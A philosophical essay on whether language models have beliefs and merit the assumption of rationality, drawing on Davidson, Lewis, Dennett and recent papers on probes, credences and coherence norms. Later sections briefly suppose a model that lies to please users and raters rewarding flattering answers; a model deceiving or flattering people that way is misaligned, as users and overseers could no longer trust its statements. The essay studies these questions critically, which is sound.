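The philosopher Donald Davidson took up the same problem for speech. He imagined a radical interpreter, who must work out what a speaker means and believes without already knowing the language or having detailed information about the speaker's beliefs. According to its abstract, *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) holds that the interpreter's theory must specify meanings and beliefs together, and suggests decision theory as a model for doing so.

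An interpreter seems to be stuck in a circle, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to learn what her sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson thought that the interpreter could tell which sentences the speaker holds true before knowing what any of them mean. His way out of the circle was to assume that the speaker is mostly right, and then work out what her sentences would have to mean. If she accepts "Il pleut" when it is raining and rejects it when it isn't, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

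Under the principle of charity, an interpreter reads a speaker so that most of her beliefs come out true and coherent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Coherence is close to the rationality assumption. Correspondence requires that the speaker's beliefs mostly match the world as the interpreter sees it, which supports the assumption that she knows what other people know.

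Charity also applies between people who share a language. Davidson imagined a companion who watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently than his listener does. She can choose between these explanations only because she already takes him to be right about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat and that it has masts.

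Davidson concluded that interpreting others requires charity. People can only disagree about something if they share some beliefs about it, so people who shared no beliefs about boats could not disagree about a particular boat. According to *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, if nobody could charitably interpret some behaviour that looked like speech, we would come to doubt that it was speech.

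However, even if interpreters can't do without charity, it's not obvious that anything follows about belief itself. A detective needs traces to solve a case, but some culprits leave none. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as inferring the standards for correct belief attribution from the constraints on a successful interpreter. This inference needs the further premise that there is nothing more to having a belief than what an ideal interpreter could find.

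### Lewis's constraints and the principle of humanity

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, avoids this difficulty by asking a different question. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and everything he would do in other circumstances. He then asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. How anyone could find this out in practice is beside the point. Lewis proposes six constraints on a correct answer:

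- Charity: Karl believes roughly what we would have believed in his place, and desires what we would have desired.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each thing he does has the highest expected utility of the alternatives.
- Truthfulness: his words have the meanings that would make him party to a convention of speaking truthfully. For example, he wants to shout "Lion!" only when there is one, and expects the same of others.
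- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: unless he has a reason to deceive or keep quiet, the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
- Triangle: he has the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or in ours.

For Lewis, these principles are part of what the word "belief" means, not just useful rules for interpreters. They come from a common-sense theory of persons, and a system of states only counts as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings if it more or less conforms to that theory. Lewis says repeatedly that the fit is only approximate, so his account doesn't require Karl to be perfectly rational.

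Lewis also thought that Davidson's method relied too much on language and too little on how beliefs show in other behaviour. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, of which speech is only one part, and only then work out what his words mean. He suspected that Davidson's problem, taken alone, might have no determinate answer.

Lewis first gives a crude version of charity, which attributes our own beliefs to Karl, the person being interpreted, wherever the other constraints allow it. His improved version requires that some single method of learning from evidence lead to roughly our beliefs when applied to our evidence, and to roughly Karl's when applied to his. So we should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made in his position, but not those of our beliefs that he has had no reason to share.

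The improved version is close to the philosopher Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, usually traced to his *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). According to MDWiki's *Richard Grandy*, an interpreter must assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality in some way. The interpreter then attributes the attitudes she supposes she would have in the speaker's circumstances.

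Anna's flight to France is diverted to Geneva while she sleeps. She wakes as the plane lands and says, "It's good to be back in France." An interpreter who wanted to make her beliefs true could decide that she uses "France" to mean Switzerland. The principle of humanity recommends the obvious interpretation, that she means France and has made a mistake anyone in her position would have made.

To apply this principle, an interpreter has to know what Anna's circumstances have been, and he usually knows very little about them. He fills the gaps by assuming that, like most people around him, she went to school, has seen maps of Europe and follows the news. He uses this shared-knowledge assumption to work out what evidence she is likely to have had, and the rationality assumption to infer what she would conclude from it. Someone interpreting a believer with a very unfamiliar history could be right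 to assume that it is rational and still have little idea what it believes.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting what something will do, which he calls the intentional stance. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

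In Dennett's example, an observer hears Mrs. Gardner on the phone, asking whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then telling him to pick up a bottle of wine. The observer predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who could track every particle would make the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near miss on the route. He would also miss a real pattern if he didn't see that many different movements would have led to the same dinner.

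Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the agent with all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to what it wants. The rule requires relevance because people in a crowded room, for example, don't usually know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although they could easily work it out. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

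For Dennett, being a believer is just being a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. To believe that p is to be a system whose best interpretation, meaning the most predictive one, includes the belief that p. This is a form of interpretationism, though Dennett also calls himself a realist. He holds that people can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

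A lectern, for example, might seem to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and to want above all to stay there. It does stay there, but everyone already knew it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the interpretation has no predictive value. Being interpretable as perfectly rational isn't enough for the lectern to have beliefs.

### Are people rational enough?

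Dennett starts by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. He then weakens this assumption as circumstances require, and for people he has to weaken it considerably.

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

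A charitable interpreter could say that the students took the first option to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. Listeners often draw inferences like this, and on that reading the students made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by rewording the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement. Of the 75 people who saw this version, 57% still chose the second option. So a reasonable reading of the question may explain some of the original answers, but most people still made the error when the wording ruled that reading out. Without a check like this, an interpreter can explain away almost any error by reinterpreting what the speaker meant.

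If having beliefs required perfect rationality, most of these students would have none, which is absurd. Defenders of charity reply that describing the students' mistake requires crediting them with many beliefs that fit together. The students understood the description, knew what bank tellers and feminists are, and had views about which of them Linda resembles. Charity requires interpreters to attribute a largely coherent set of beliefs, which can include errors.

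The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this still conceded too much to rationality. In an example from 1981, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. People can easily explain that he subtracted wrong. But it is hard to see how an interpreter could describe his mistake if they had to credit him with the beliefs a rational agent ought to have. On Stich's own account, when we say that someone believes something, we compare their mental state with the one we would express in the same words. We make similar mistakes in arithmetic, so we can attribute them to the boy.

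Dennett replied that what the boy believes is less clear than it seems. He might think that 25 minus 12 is 11, he might think he has handed over 13 cents, or he might not have thought about it at all. If the customer points out the error, the boy may blush and hand over the missing two cents. Dennett held that in such cases there is sometimes no fact of the matter about exactly what a person believes. This is plausible for a passing slip, but less so if the boy gives everyone 11 cents all afternoon and defends his arithmetic when customers complain. The belief that 25 minus 12 is 11 would then be part of the best explanation of what he does.

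Stich is right that attributing a belief does not require treating the believer as ideal. But his alternative still gives rationality an indirect role, because most of us are fairly coherent about coins and change, and anyone similar to us will be too. Another of his examples shows how much related beliefs matter. Mrs. T, an elderly woman who has been losing her memory, is asked what happened to President McKinley. She answers that he was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is alive or dead, or what it means to be assassinated. Few people would say that she believes McKinley was assassinated, even though she gives the right answer.

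In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that having beliefs requires some rationality, but that nothing finite could be ideally rational. Checking by truth table whether 138 logically independent beliefs are consistent would take 2¹³⁸ rows. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished, even if it had started at the Big Bang. Cherniak therefore proposed weaker conditions. A believer must make some, though not all, of the inferences that are apparently useful to it, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies from its beliefs.

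Cherniak's conditions don't require perfect rationality, but they keep a link between belief and rationality. However, the word "some" in these conditions is vague. They exclude a system that never draws any conclusions and include an ordinary person, but they don't give a threshold between the two.

Lewis later relaxed his account in a different way. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that Karl should be considered along with others of his kind. If the content of a human mental state depends on the role it typically plays in human beings, a very confused person can still have beliefs because the same states work properly in most people. This only helps if there is a relevant kind and most of its members are reasonably rational.

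### Is rationality the only possible constraint?

Some degree of rationality is still necessary under all these replies. Representationalists, who hold that a belief is a particular kind of internal state, can challenge an earlier step in the argument. They can agree that Nadia's purchase fits two sets of beliefs and desires, but say that what she believes and wants depends on which set is in her head. Dennett compares having a belief, on this view, to having a virus, which a person either has or hasn't caught. A doctor may have to diagnose the virus from typical symptoms, but whether the patient is infected doesn't depend on those symptoms.

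For a representationalist, rationality is evidence about what a person believes, and how good that evidence is depends on the person. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, ask whether attributing beliefs has to involve standards of rationality at all. But a representationalist needs to explain what makes an internal state the belief that it will rain, rather than some other belief or no belief. If the explanation involves the state's role in reasoning and action, it relies on some of the pattern that interpretationists describe. Mrs. T presumably still has some trace in her brain that produces the sentence about McKinley, but it seems wrong to call it a belief because so little else in her thinking depends on it.

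The requirement that most of a speaker's beliefs be true is more open to doubt than the requirement that they be coherent. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, sceptical worries about the external world could not arise. They clearly do, so he rejects Davidson's principle. Someone whose whole life was an elaborate illusion could apparently have coherent beliefs that were mostly false. Davidson would deny this, but the principle of humanity allows it, because anyone else in the same position would have been fooled too.

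### What the argument gives an interpreter

Suppose someone believes p, and q follows from p in one short step. If the argument works, it supports a general claim:

- If a person has beliefs, then in most cases where they believe something and an obvious consequence of it matters to what they are doing, they believe the consequence too.

It doesn't support the particular claim that a reader of the Lyon sentence needs:

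- This person believes p, so this person believes q.

Someone who draws 95 out of every 100 obvious and useful conclusions is easily rational enough to have beliefs, but they have still missed five. An interpreter who knew this about them, and nothing else, could reasonably be 95% confident that they had drawn any given conclusion. But Davidson, Lewis and Dennett don't supply such a number, and mistakes don't fall at random. A person may be nearly perfect with places and hopeless with percentages, so an interpreter who wants to rely on one particular conclusion needs to know how the person does with conclusions of that sort. (Long chains are worse still. At 95% a step, and if the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten of them is about 60%.)

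A person's actions can help show which implications of her beliefs she also believes. Dennett's interpreter considers only the implications that are relevant to the agent's current situation. If a colleague flying to Lyon withdraws euros for her trip, the belief that she will land in France helps to explain why. If nothing she says or does depends on the country, attributing that belief to her doesn't help predict her behaviour. She may still agree at once if asked, in which case she can hold the belief implicitly, but her being largely rational doesn't guarantee that she would agree.

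The argument also leaves open whether a new kind of speaker has beliefs or is rational, because its conclusion is only that anything with beliefs must be largely rational. To find out, an interpreter has to try attributing beliefs to the speaker and see whether they predict anything the interpreter didn't already know.

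## Does a language model qualify for the assumption of rationality?

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The attribution is useful when it helps people understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it. He thought it was perhaps never logically required, even for human beings.

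By this standard a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold. Attributing that belief to it lets us predict that it will turn on the heating, as a cold person might. But a person who believes the room is too cold probably also believes that a jumper would help, and a thermostat doesn't. McCarthy therefore attributed mental qualities to machines one at a time, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". He declined to answer critics who demanded that a machine do something further before it could be credited with any mental quality.

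*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives several reasons to explain a program by its beliefs even when we have its complete code. The program's current state may be hard to observe, and simulating it may be a billion times too slow. It is also often easier to find a fault by asking which false belief would explain it. Much the same applies to language models. Anyone with a model's weights could in principle calculate whether it will recommend euros or francs, but it is far easier to find out which country it thinks Lyon is in.

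It is harder for a belief attribution to be legitimate than to be useful. When we say that a colleague believes her flight lands in Lyon, people will expect her, among other things, to plan on paying in euros and not to be surprised to hear French at the airport. Saying that a model believes something conveys the same kind of information only if the model's outputs fit together in the same way.

### The case for crediting models with beliefs

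*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that interpretationists choose between explanations by weighing simplicity against accuracy. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is at least as simple and better predicts what the apple would do in other circumstances. When a man buys a cup of coffee, the better explanation is that he wants coffee and believes that buying it is the best way to get it. An explanation in terms of his cells would be much more complicated, and not accurate enough to make up for it. Similarly, an interpretationist can say that a language model believes that Lyon is in France if this predicts the model's answers nearly as well as a calculation with billions of weights.

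The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks the underlying machinery doesn't matter. He calls belief a superficial property, meaning that what someone believes depends entirely on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience. Judged by behaviour alone, robots and language models may soon have beliefs, and perhaps already do. If conscious experience is also essential, the question is harder, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a model has any.

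Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest position, which is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what they consider a plain observation: ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it tells them that it is Paris. They then add a series of links, including these:

- If something regularly gets different questions about a subject right, it has some knowledge of that subject.
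- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and so has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can select actions to reach its goals, and answers to address questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever treat each of these links as a reasonable inference that only strong evidence would overturn, not as true by definition.

The link from answers to knowledge is the easiest to doubt. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar argument too simple, because we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Cappelen and Dever could reply that snow doesn't understand questions. However, whether a model understands them is part of what the sceptic disputes, so their starting observation will mostly persuade people who already accept it.

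Cappelen and Dever also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to conclude that a model is just a text predictor because it predicts text, which is much like Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. The second, which Cappelen and Dever call the performance–existence fallacy, is to treat a model's poor performance as evidence that it has no mind. But children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

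They are right about children. But if a model can have beliefs and still make bizarre mistakes, learning that it has beliefs doesn't much help the reader of the Lyon sentence. She wants to know whether this model has combined what it says about the flight with what it knows about Lyon, and its mistakes are some of the best evidence of whether it has.

### Are models stable enough to have beliefs?

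Beliefs only predict behaviour in combination with desires, so an interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a model only if it also has something like goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It is natural to explain such a character's actions by its desires and beliefs about the party.

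In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment they discuss, Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a model's internal activations, to work out whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data. The model did equally well on those games, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised games.

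Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Their best evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent can divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. We would naturally say that it wants the tests to pass and believes one is failing. But they think the case is complicated because users set the agent's goals and each session begins without any memory of the last. Training, hidden instructions and the user's requests also influence what the agent does, with no clear order of priority among them.

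The fact that users set the goals seems least worrying. A translator's clients decide what she translates, but she still has beliefs about what the words mean. The lack of a clear order of priority among those goals is a bigger problem, because someone who doesn't know what an agent is trying to do can't infer much about its beliefs from its actions.

The most serious threat, according to Goldstein and Levinstein, is instability. A small change in how someone phrases a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies that seem worth developing:

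- Each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess wants to win at chess, and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday.
- The model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. Its unstable answers would then be evidence of lying.

Both replies have problems. If each conversation produces a new agent, then seeing a model reason well in one conversation isn't enough reason to expect the same in the next. The fact that both agents run on the same weights may provide further reason, depending on how similar the conversations are. As for lying, an interpreter could use it to explain away almost any contradiction, so that reply would need independent support, such as evidence that the contradictions appear only where they would please somebody. Goldstein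 and Levinstein call for more research on how much models' strategies change with the prompt, and conclude that the matter is open.

### Quasi-beliefs and a core of consistency

Some of this dispute is about the word "belief". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets that part aside by describing models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that p, whether or not it truly does. For example, a model that reliably places Lyon in France has the quasi-belief that Lyon is in France. Someone who thinks that models have no minds can agree with this, because having a quasi-belief doesn't require having a real belief.

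The notion may be too generous, since it could cover even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what users typed into questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA could then have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's beliefs are real. He may be right, but the difference in degree already matters a great deal for predicting what a system will write next. A model's quasi-belief about Lyon helps us predict what it will write about currency, trains, visas and the weather, while ELIZA's quasi-desire helps us predict another question and little else.

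Models also contradict themselves, so no interpretation will fit everything they write. Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough. This seems right as a condition for having quasi-beliefs at all, and it resembles the minimal rationality that Cherniak required of people.

In an online discussion of the idea, one commenter objected that relying on a core is dangerous because models' abilities are uneven. A model may use words as we do across a wide range of cases and then do something bizarre in an unfamiliar context. The commenter suggested describing a separate kind of belief for each context, with its own list of what does and doesn't follow from it.

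Taken to its limit, this proposal would make attributing beliefs pointless, because a belief that applied only in one context would not help us predict anything about others. But the objection is a good one, because a core of consistency can justify interpreting a model as believing that Lyon is in France without showing where the core ends. With people, we have a rough idea where it ends. For example, we expect a tired traveller to get time zones wrong, but not to forget which country she is flying to.

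### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

If a model places Lyon in France and later in Switzerland, most people would say it has done something wrong. Hofweber and colleagues ask why this should count as a fault. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

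Hofweber and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that an internal state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false makes it defective. For example, if someone believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant and she isn't, her belief is defective, but nothing would be wrong with her imagining it.

On this view, a model that has only been pretrained has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Pretraining adjusts those states to predict text, so a state fulfills its function whenever it improves the predictions. A simple but inaccurate representation of the world might even predict the text better than an accurate one.

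Such a model doesn't seem to need to be coherent either. Its training text often contradicts itself, and a model that reproduces the contradictions has learned the text well. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so their beliefs shouldn't contradict each other even when their evidence conflicts.

Hofweber and colleagues think that truth can become a standard for a model's internal states in at least three ways:

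- Developers can fine-tune the model on human ratings that reward truthful answers, as they commonly do for assistants.
- They can connect it to the world through something like perception, for example with a camera.
- They can choose its training text for being true. It isn't enough that the text happens to be true, because the states must have the function of being true.

If a model's internal states aim at truth, they should also be coherent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true and at least one of them must miss that aim. Hofweber and colleagues therefore hold that norms of coherence apply to assistants fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not generally to base models.

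Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what they think is true, so the fine-tuned states may aim at agreeing with raters rather than at truth. They answer that perception raises a similar problem for people, who may only have access to how the world appears. This reply is reasonable, but the two cases may differ in practice, because raters can prefer flattering answers, while the way things look doesn't usually change to suit the viewer's wishes.

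Something can also be subject to a norm without meeting it, as a speeding driver is subject to the speed limit. Someone planning to cross the road needs to know how fast the driver is going. Similarly, the reader of the Lyon sentence needs the model's beliefs to actually fit together. Hofweber and colleagues argue mainly that the norms apply, and leave it to experiments to determine how well models meet them.

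Such experiments are hard to interpret because a fine-tuned model is required both to be coherent and to reproduce its training text, which may be incoherent. If the model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have succeeded in reproducing incoherent text. To separate these explanations, researchers need to control how coherent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion study in which they trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial text. The model's internal probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was, which they take as largely favouring the view that rational norms affect models. This evidence seems weak, since a system that only modelled its training data would also become less coherent as the data did.

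### How strongly does a model believe something?

Coherence also applies to degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. If Nadia's credence in rain is 0.6, her credence in no rain should be 0.4. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a high probability for the token "France" is not in itself a credence in any claim about France. Hofweber and colleagues connect token probabilities to credences by looking at how the model would answer a yes-or-no question. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection.

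Let AS be the set of ways to assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and let DS be the set of ways to dissent. For any claim p, add up the probabilities that the model gives to each:

as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all s in AS

ds(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all s in DS

The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the sum of the probabilities of assent and dissent excludes evasive replies, such as "As an AI model, I can't discuss that." Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain village airstrip is in France, and the model assigns a total probability of 0.60 to replies that assent, 0.15 to replies that dissent and 0.25 to all others. Its credence that the airstrip is in France is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. As an approximation, one can use only the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no".

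Suppose we also use a separate question to measure the model's credence that the airstrip is not in France, and get 0.4. The two credences add up to 1.2, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues chose a definition that allows this because they want to measure a model's credences before asking whether they are rational.

To explain what is wrong with the credences, they use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. In this example, we can compare the model's credences with 0.7 and 0.3, which do add up to 1:

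| Credences (in France, not in France) | Score if it is in France | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent credences are more accurate wherever the airstrip is. Joyce proved more generally that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case. This is a reason for a model to be coherent if its goal is truth, but not if its goal is only to match its training text.

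The definition assigns a credence to every claim anyone could ask about, so it covers unstated beliefs too. This makes it easy to measure whether the model in the Lyon example believes that the flight lands in France. However, a high value shows only that the model would probably assent if asked, not that it took the country into account when it wrote the rest of the itinerary. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their method captures only revealed belief, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

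### Four requirements for an internal belief

Ramsey's method of measuring belief through bets won't help much with language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive its winnings and that it isn't clear it would want them. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a way the model marks claims as true or false and uses those marks to generate text.

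They set out four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to be right, the beliefs that we read off the representation are mostly true. This is a relative of the principle of charity.
- Coherence: the beliefs are roughly consistent, and they stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They also extend to combinations, so if we can measure belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", we can measure belief in both together.
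- Uniformity: the same representation works across subjects, whether the claims are about cities, numbers or job candidates.
- Use: the model relies on the representation in producing its output. For example, if researchers change the internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become worse at advising people what to take out in the rain.

No single requirement is enough. Accuracy can't distinguish what the model takes to be true from what is easy to verify online, because the two coincide on any list of well-known facts. Coherence is also insufficient, because the model's representation of what most Westerners believe might be as consistent as its own beliefs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general strategy behind such tests, which is to list the functions characteristic of belief and then check whether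 an internal state performs them. An incomplete or mistaken list can therefore lead to a wrong verdict.

Uniformity is the most controversial item on this list. Many theories of belief don't require it, and Schwitzgebel's view wouldn't require any particular internal representation. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds. If one representation works across all subjects, researchers can test it on familiar facts and then use it to find out what the model believes about unfamiliar ones. They cite weak evidence that current models lack uniformity: the internal direction that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model with separate representations for separate subjects might still track the truth in each. But researchers could then infer much less about its beliefs on medicine from evidence that its beliefs about cities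 fit together.

### The sceptics' case

Shanahan is wary of applying "knows", "believes" and "thinks" to language models because these words encourage people to see the systems as more human than they are. He recommends repeatedly reminding ourselves how the systems work. His argument from next-token prediction is weak for the reasons Millière and Buckner gave. Herrmann and Levinstein add a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in some matters as a by-product. Predicting text might likewise produce a system that tracks the truth, although the comparison doesn't show that it has.

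Shanahan has a better argument, which is that a system has beliefs about the world in the full sense only if it can update them on evidence from the world. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument that starts from the work of the philosopher Grace Helton:

1. Anyone who believes something ought to change the belief when they meet strong evidence against it.
2. Nobody ought to do something that they are unable to do.
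3. So a system that can't change its beliefs in response to evidence doesn't have any.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models can learn from the text in a prompt, even though their weights don't normally change after release. This is their reply to the worry that fixed weights might rule out belief. If a traveller tells a model that her flight now goes to Geneva, the model can revise the rest of the itinerary. The change lasts only as long as the conversation, but people forget things too. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that even if Helton's argument shows that the information stored in a model's weights isn't belief, a model could still have beliefs while it processes a prompt.

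Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful about revision. They think norms for updating beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what a model's evidence would be. This argument is more convincing for a model that only receives text from a user than for a coding agent. When an agent runs a test, reads that it failed and changes its plan, the test result looks very much like evidence.

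Other sceptics reject the standard that defenders of machine belief use. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. People who find it absurd to say a thermostat has beliefs will sympathise. An interpretationist can answer that simple systems have very few beliefs, or that explaining their behaviour by beliefs adds almost nothing. This may not satisfy someone who thinks belief requires understanding or experience, but that person can still ask whether a model's quasi-beliefs fit together.

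Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, raises a problem that remains even if we change the terminology. People have reasons for what they say in conversation. For example, they ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know the answer. If a model has no such reasons, or has very different ones, we can't explain its remarks as we explain a colleague's. We could still discover that its sentences about airports and countries regularly agree, but we would have to learn this by observing them, without assuming that the model was trying to make sense.

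### By default or domain by domain?

We assume that people are rational before they have said anything. When a stranger mentions a flight to Lyon, we don't first ask her to prove that she can combine two facts. The assumption is reasonable because she is a human adult, and we have a lifetime's experience of how human adults think. She may be bad at percentages, but we know that many people are, so we check her sums.

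The arguments that language models have beliefs don't entitle them to the same assumption of rationality. Cappelen and Dever's argument would show that a model has beliefs and can reason, but they insist that a mind can be very good at some things and very bad at others. Hofweber and colleagues argue that an assistant's beliefs ought to be coherent, but don't show that they are. Chalmers's core of consistency is enough to justify a weak default. We can start by reading a model's answers as an attempt to describe one consistent situation and check how well that reading fits, but we can't assume that the model has drawn a particular conclusion.

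To qualify for the assumption of rationality, a language model needs a track record in the relevant domain. A coding agent that has worked through hundreds of similar tasks has one. If it has renamed a function in one file, its user can reasonably expect it to treat the old name as out of date in the next file.

A short test can justify the assumption. Suppose a travel company asks a model 20 questions like the Lyon one, each requiring one short step from a city to its country, and the model gets them all right. If its true success rate were below 86%, it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. With 60 correct answers out of 60, the same reasoning rules out a true success rate below about 95%.

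These figures hold only if the questions are a fair sample of the cases the company cares about. With people, we can usually define a domain by its subject, because someone who knows that Lyon is in France will also deny that it is in Switzerland, and will remember both facts when she packs. But a model that answers direct questions about cities perfectly may do worse when the question contains a "not", or when the country matters only in the middle of a long itinerary. So the company should draw its 60 questions from real itineraries and word them as its customers would.

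## Do a model's words express a belief, and if so whose?

A model that is always right about cities and countries might still not believe anything it writes about them. The reader of the Lyon sentence also assumes that the sentence is sincere, meaning that it expresses a belief. Some philosophers think a model's sentences have no meaning and so can't express beliefs.

### Do the words mean anything?

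In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue from two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think that is what she means. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to whole languages, arguing that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes must also settle which one she is using. She doesn't have to think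 about this, because the intentions can be implicit in how her concepts control her words.

To support the second premise, they point out that developers train models only to predict tokens, and that "bat" has the same numerical code whether it refers to an animal or to equipment. They conclude that nothing inside the model could determine which one the word refers to.

The argument about codes is weak because the code is only the network's starting point. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the network repeatedly updates its representation of each token using information from earlier tokens. For example, when it processes "Michael Jordan plays", it combines the two names and retrieves what it has stored about the basketball player. It can also represent "bat" differently after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. This doesn't prove that the representation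 refers to animals, but the shared code isn't evidence against it.

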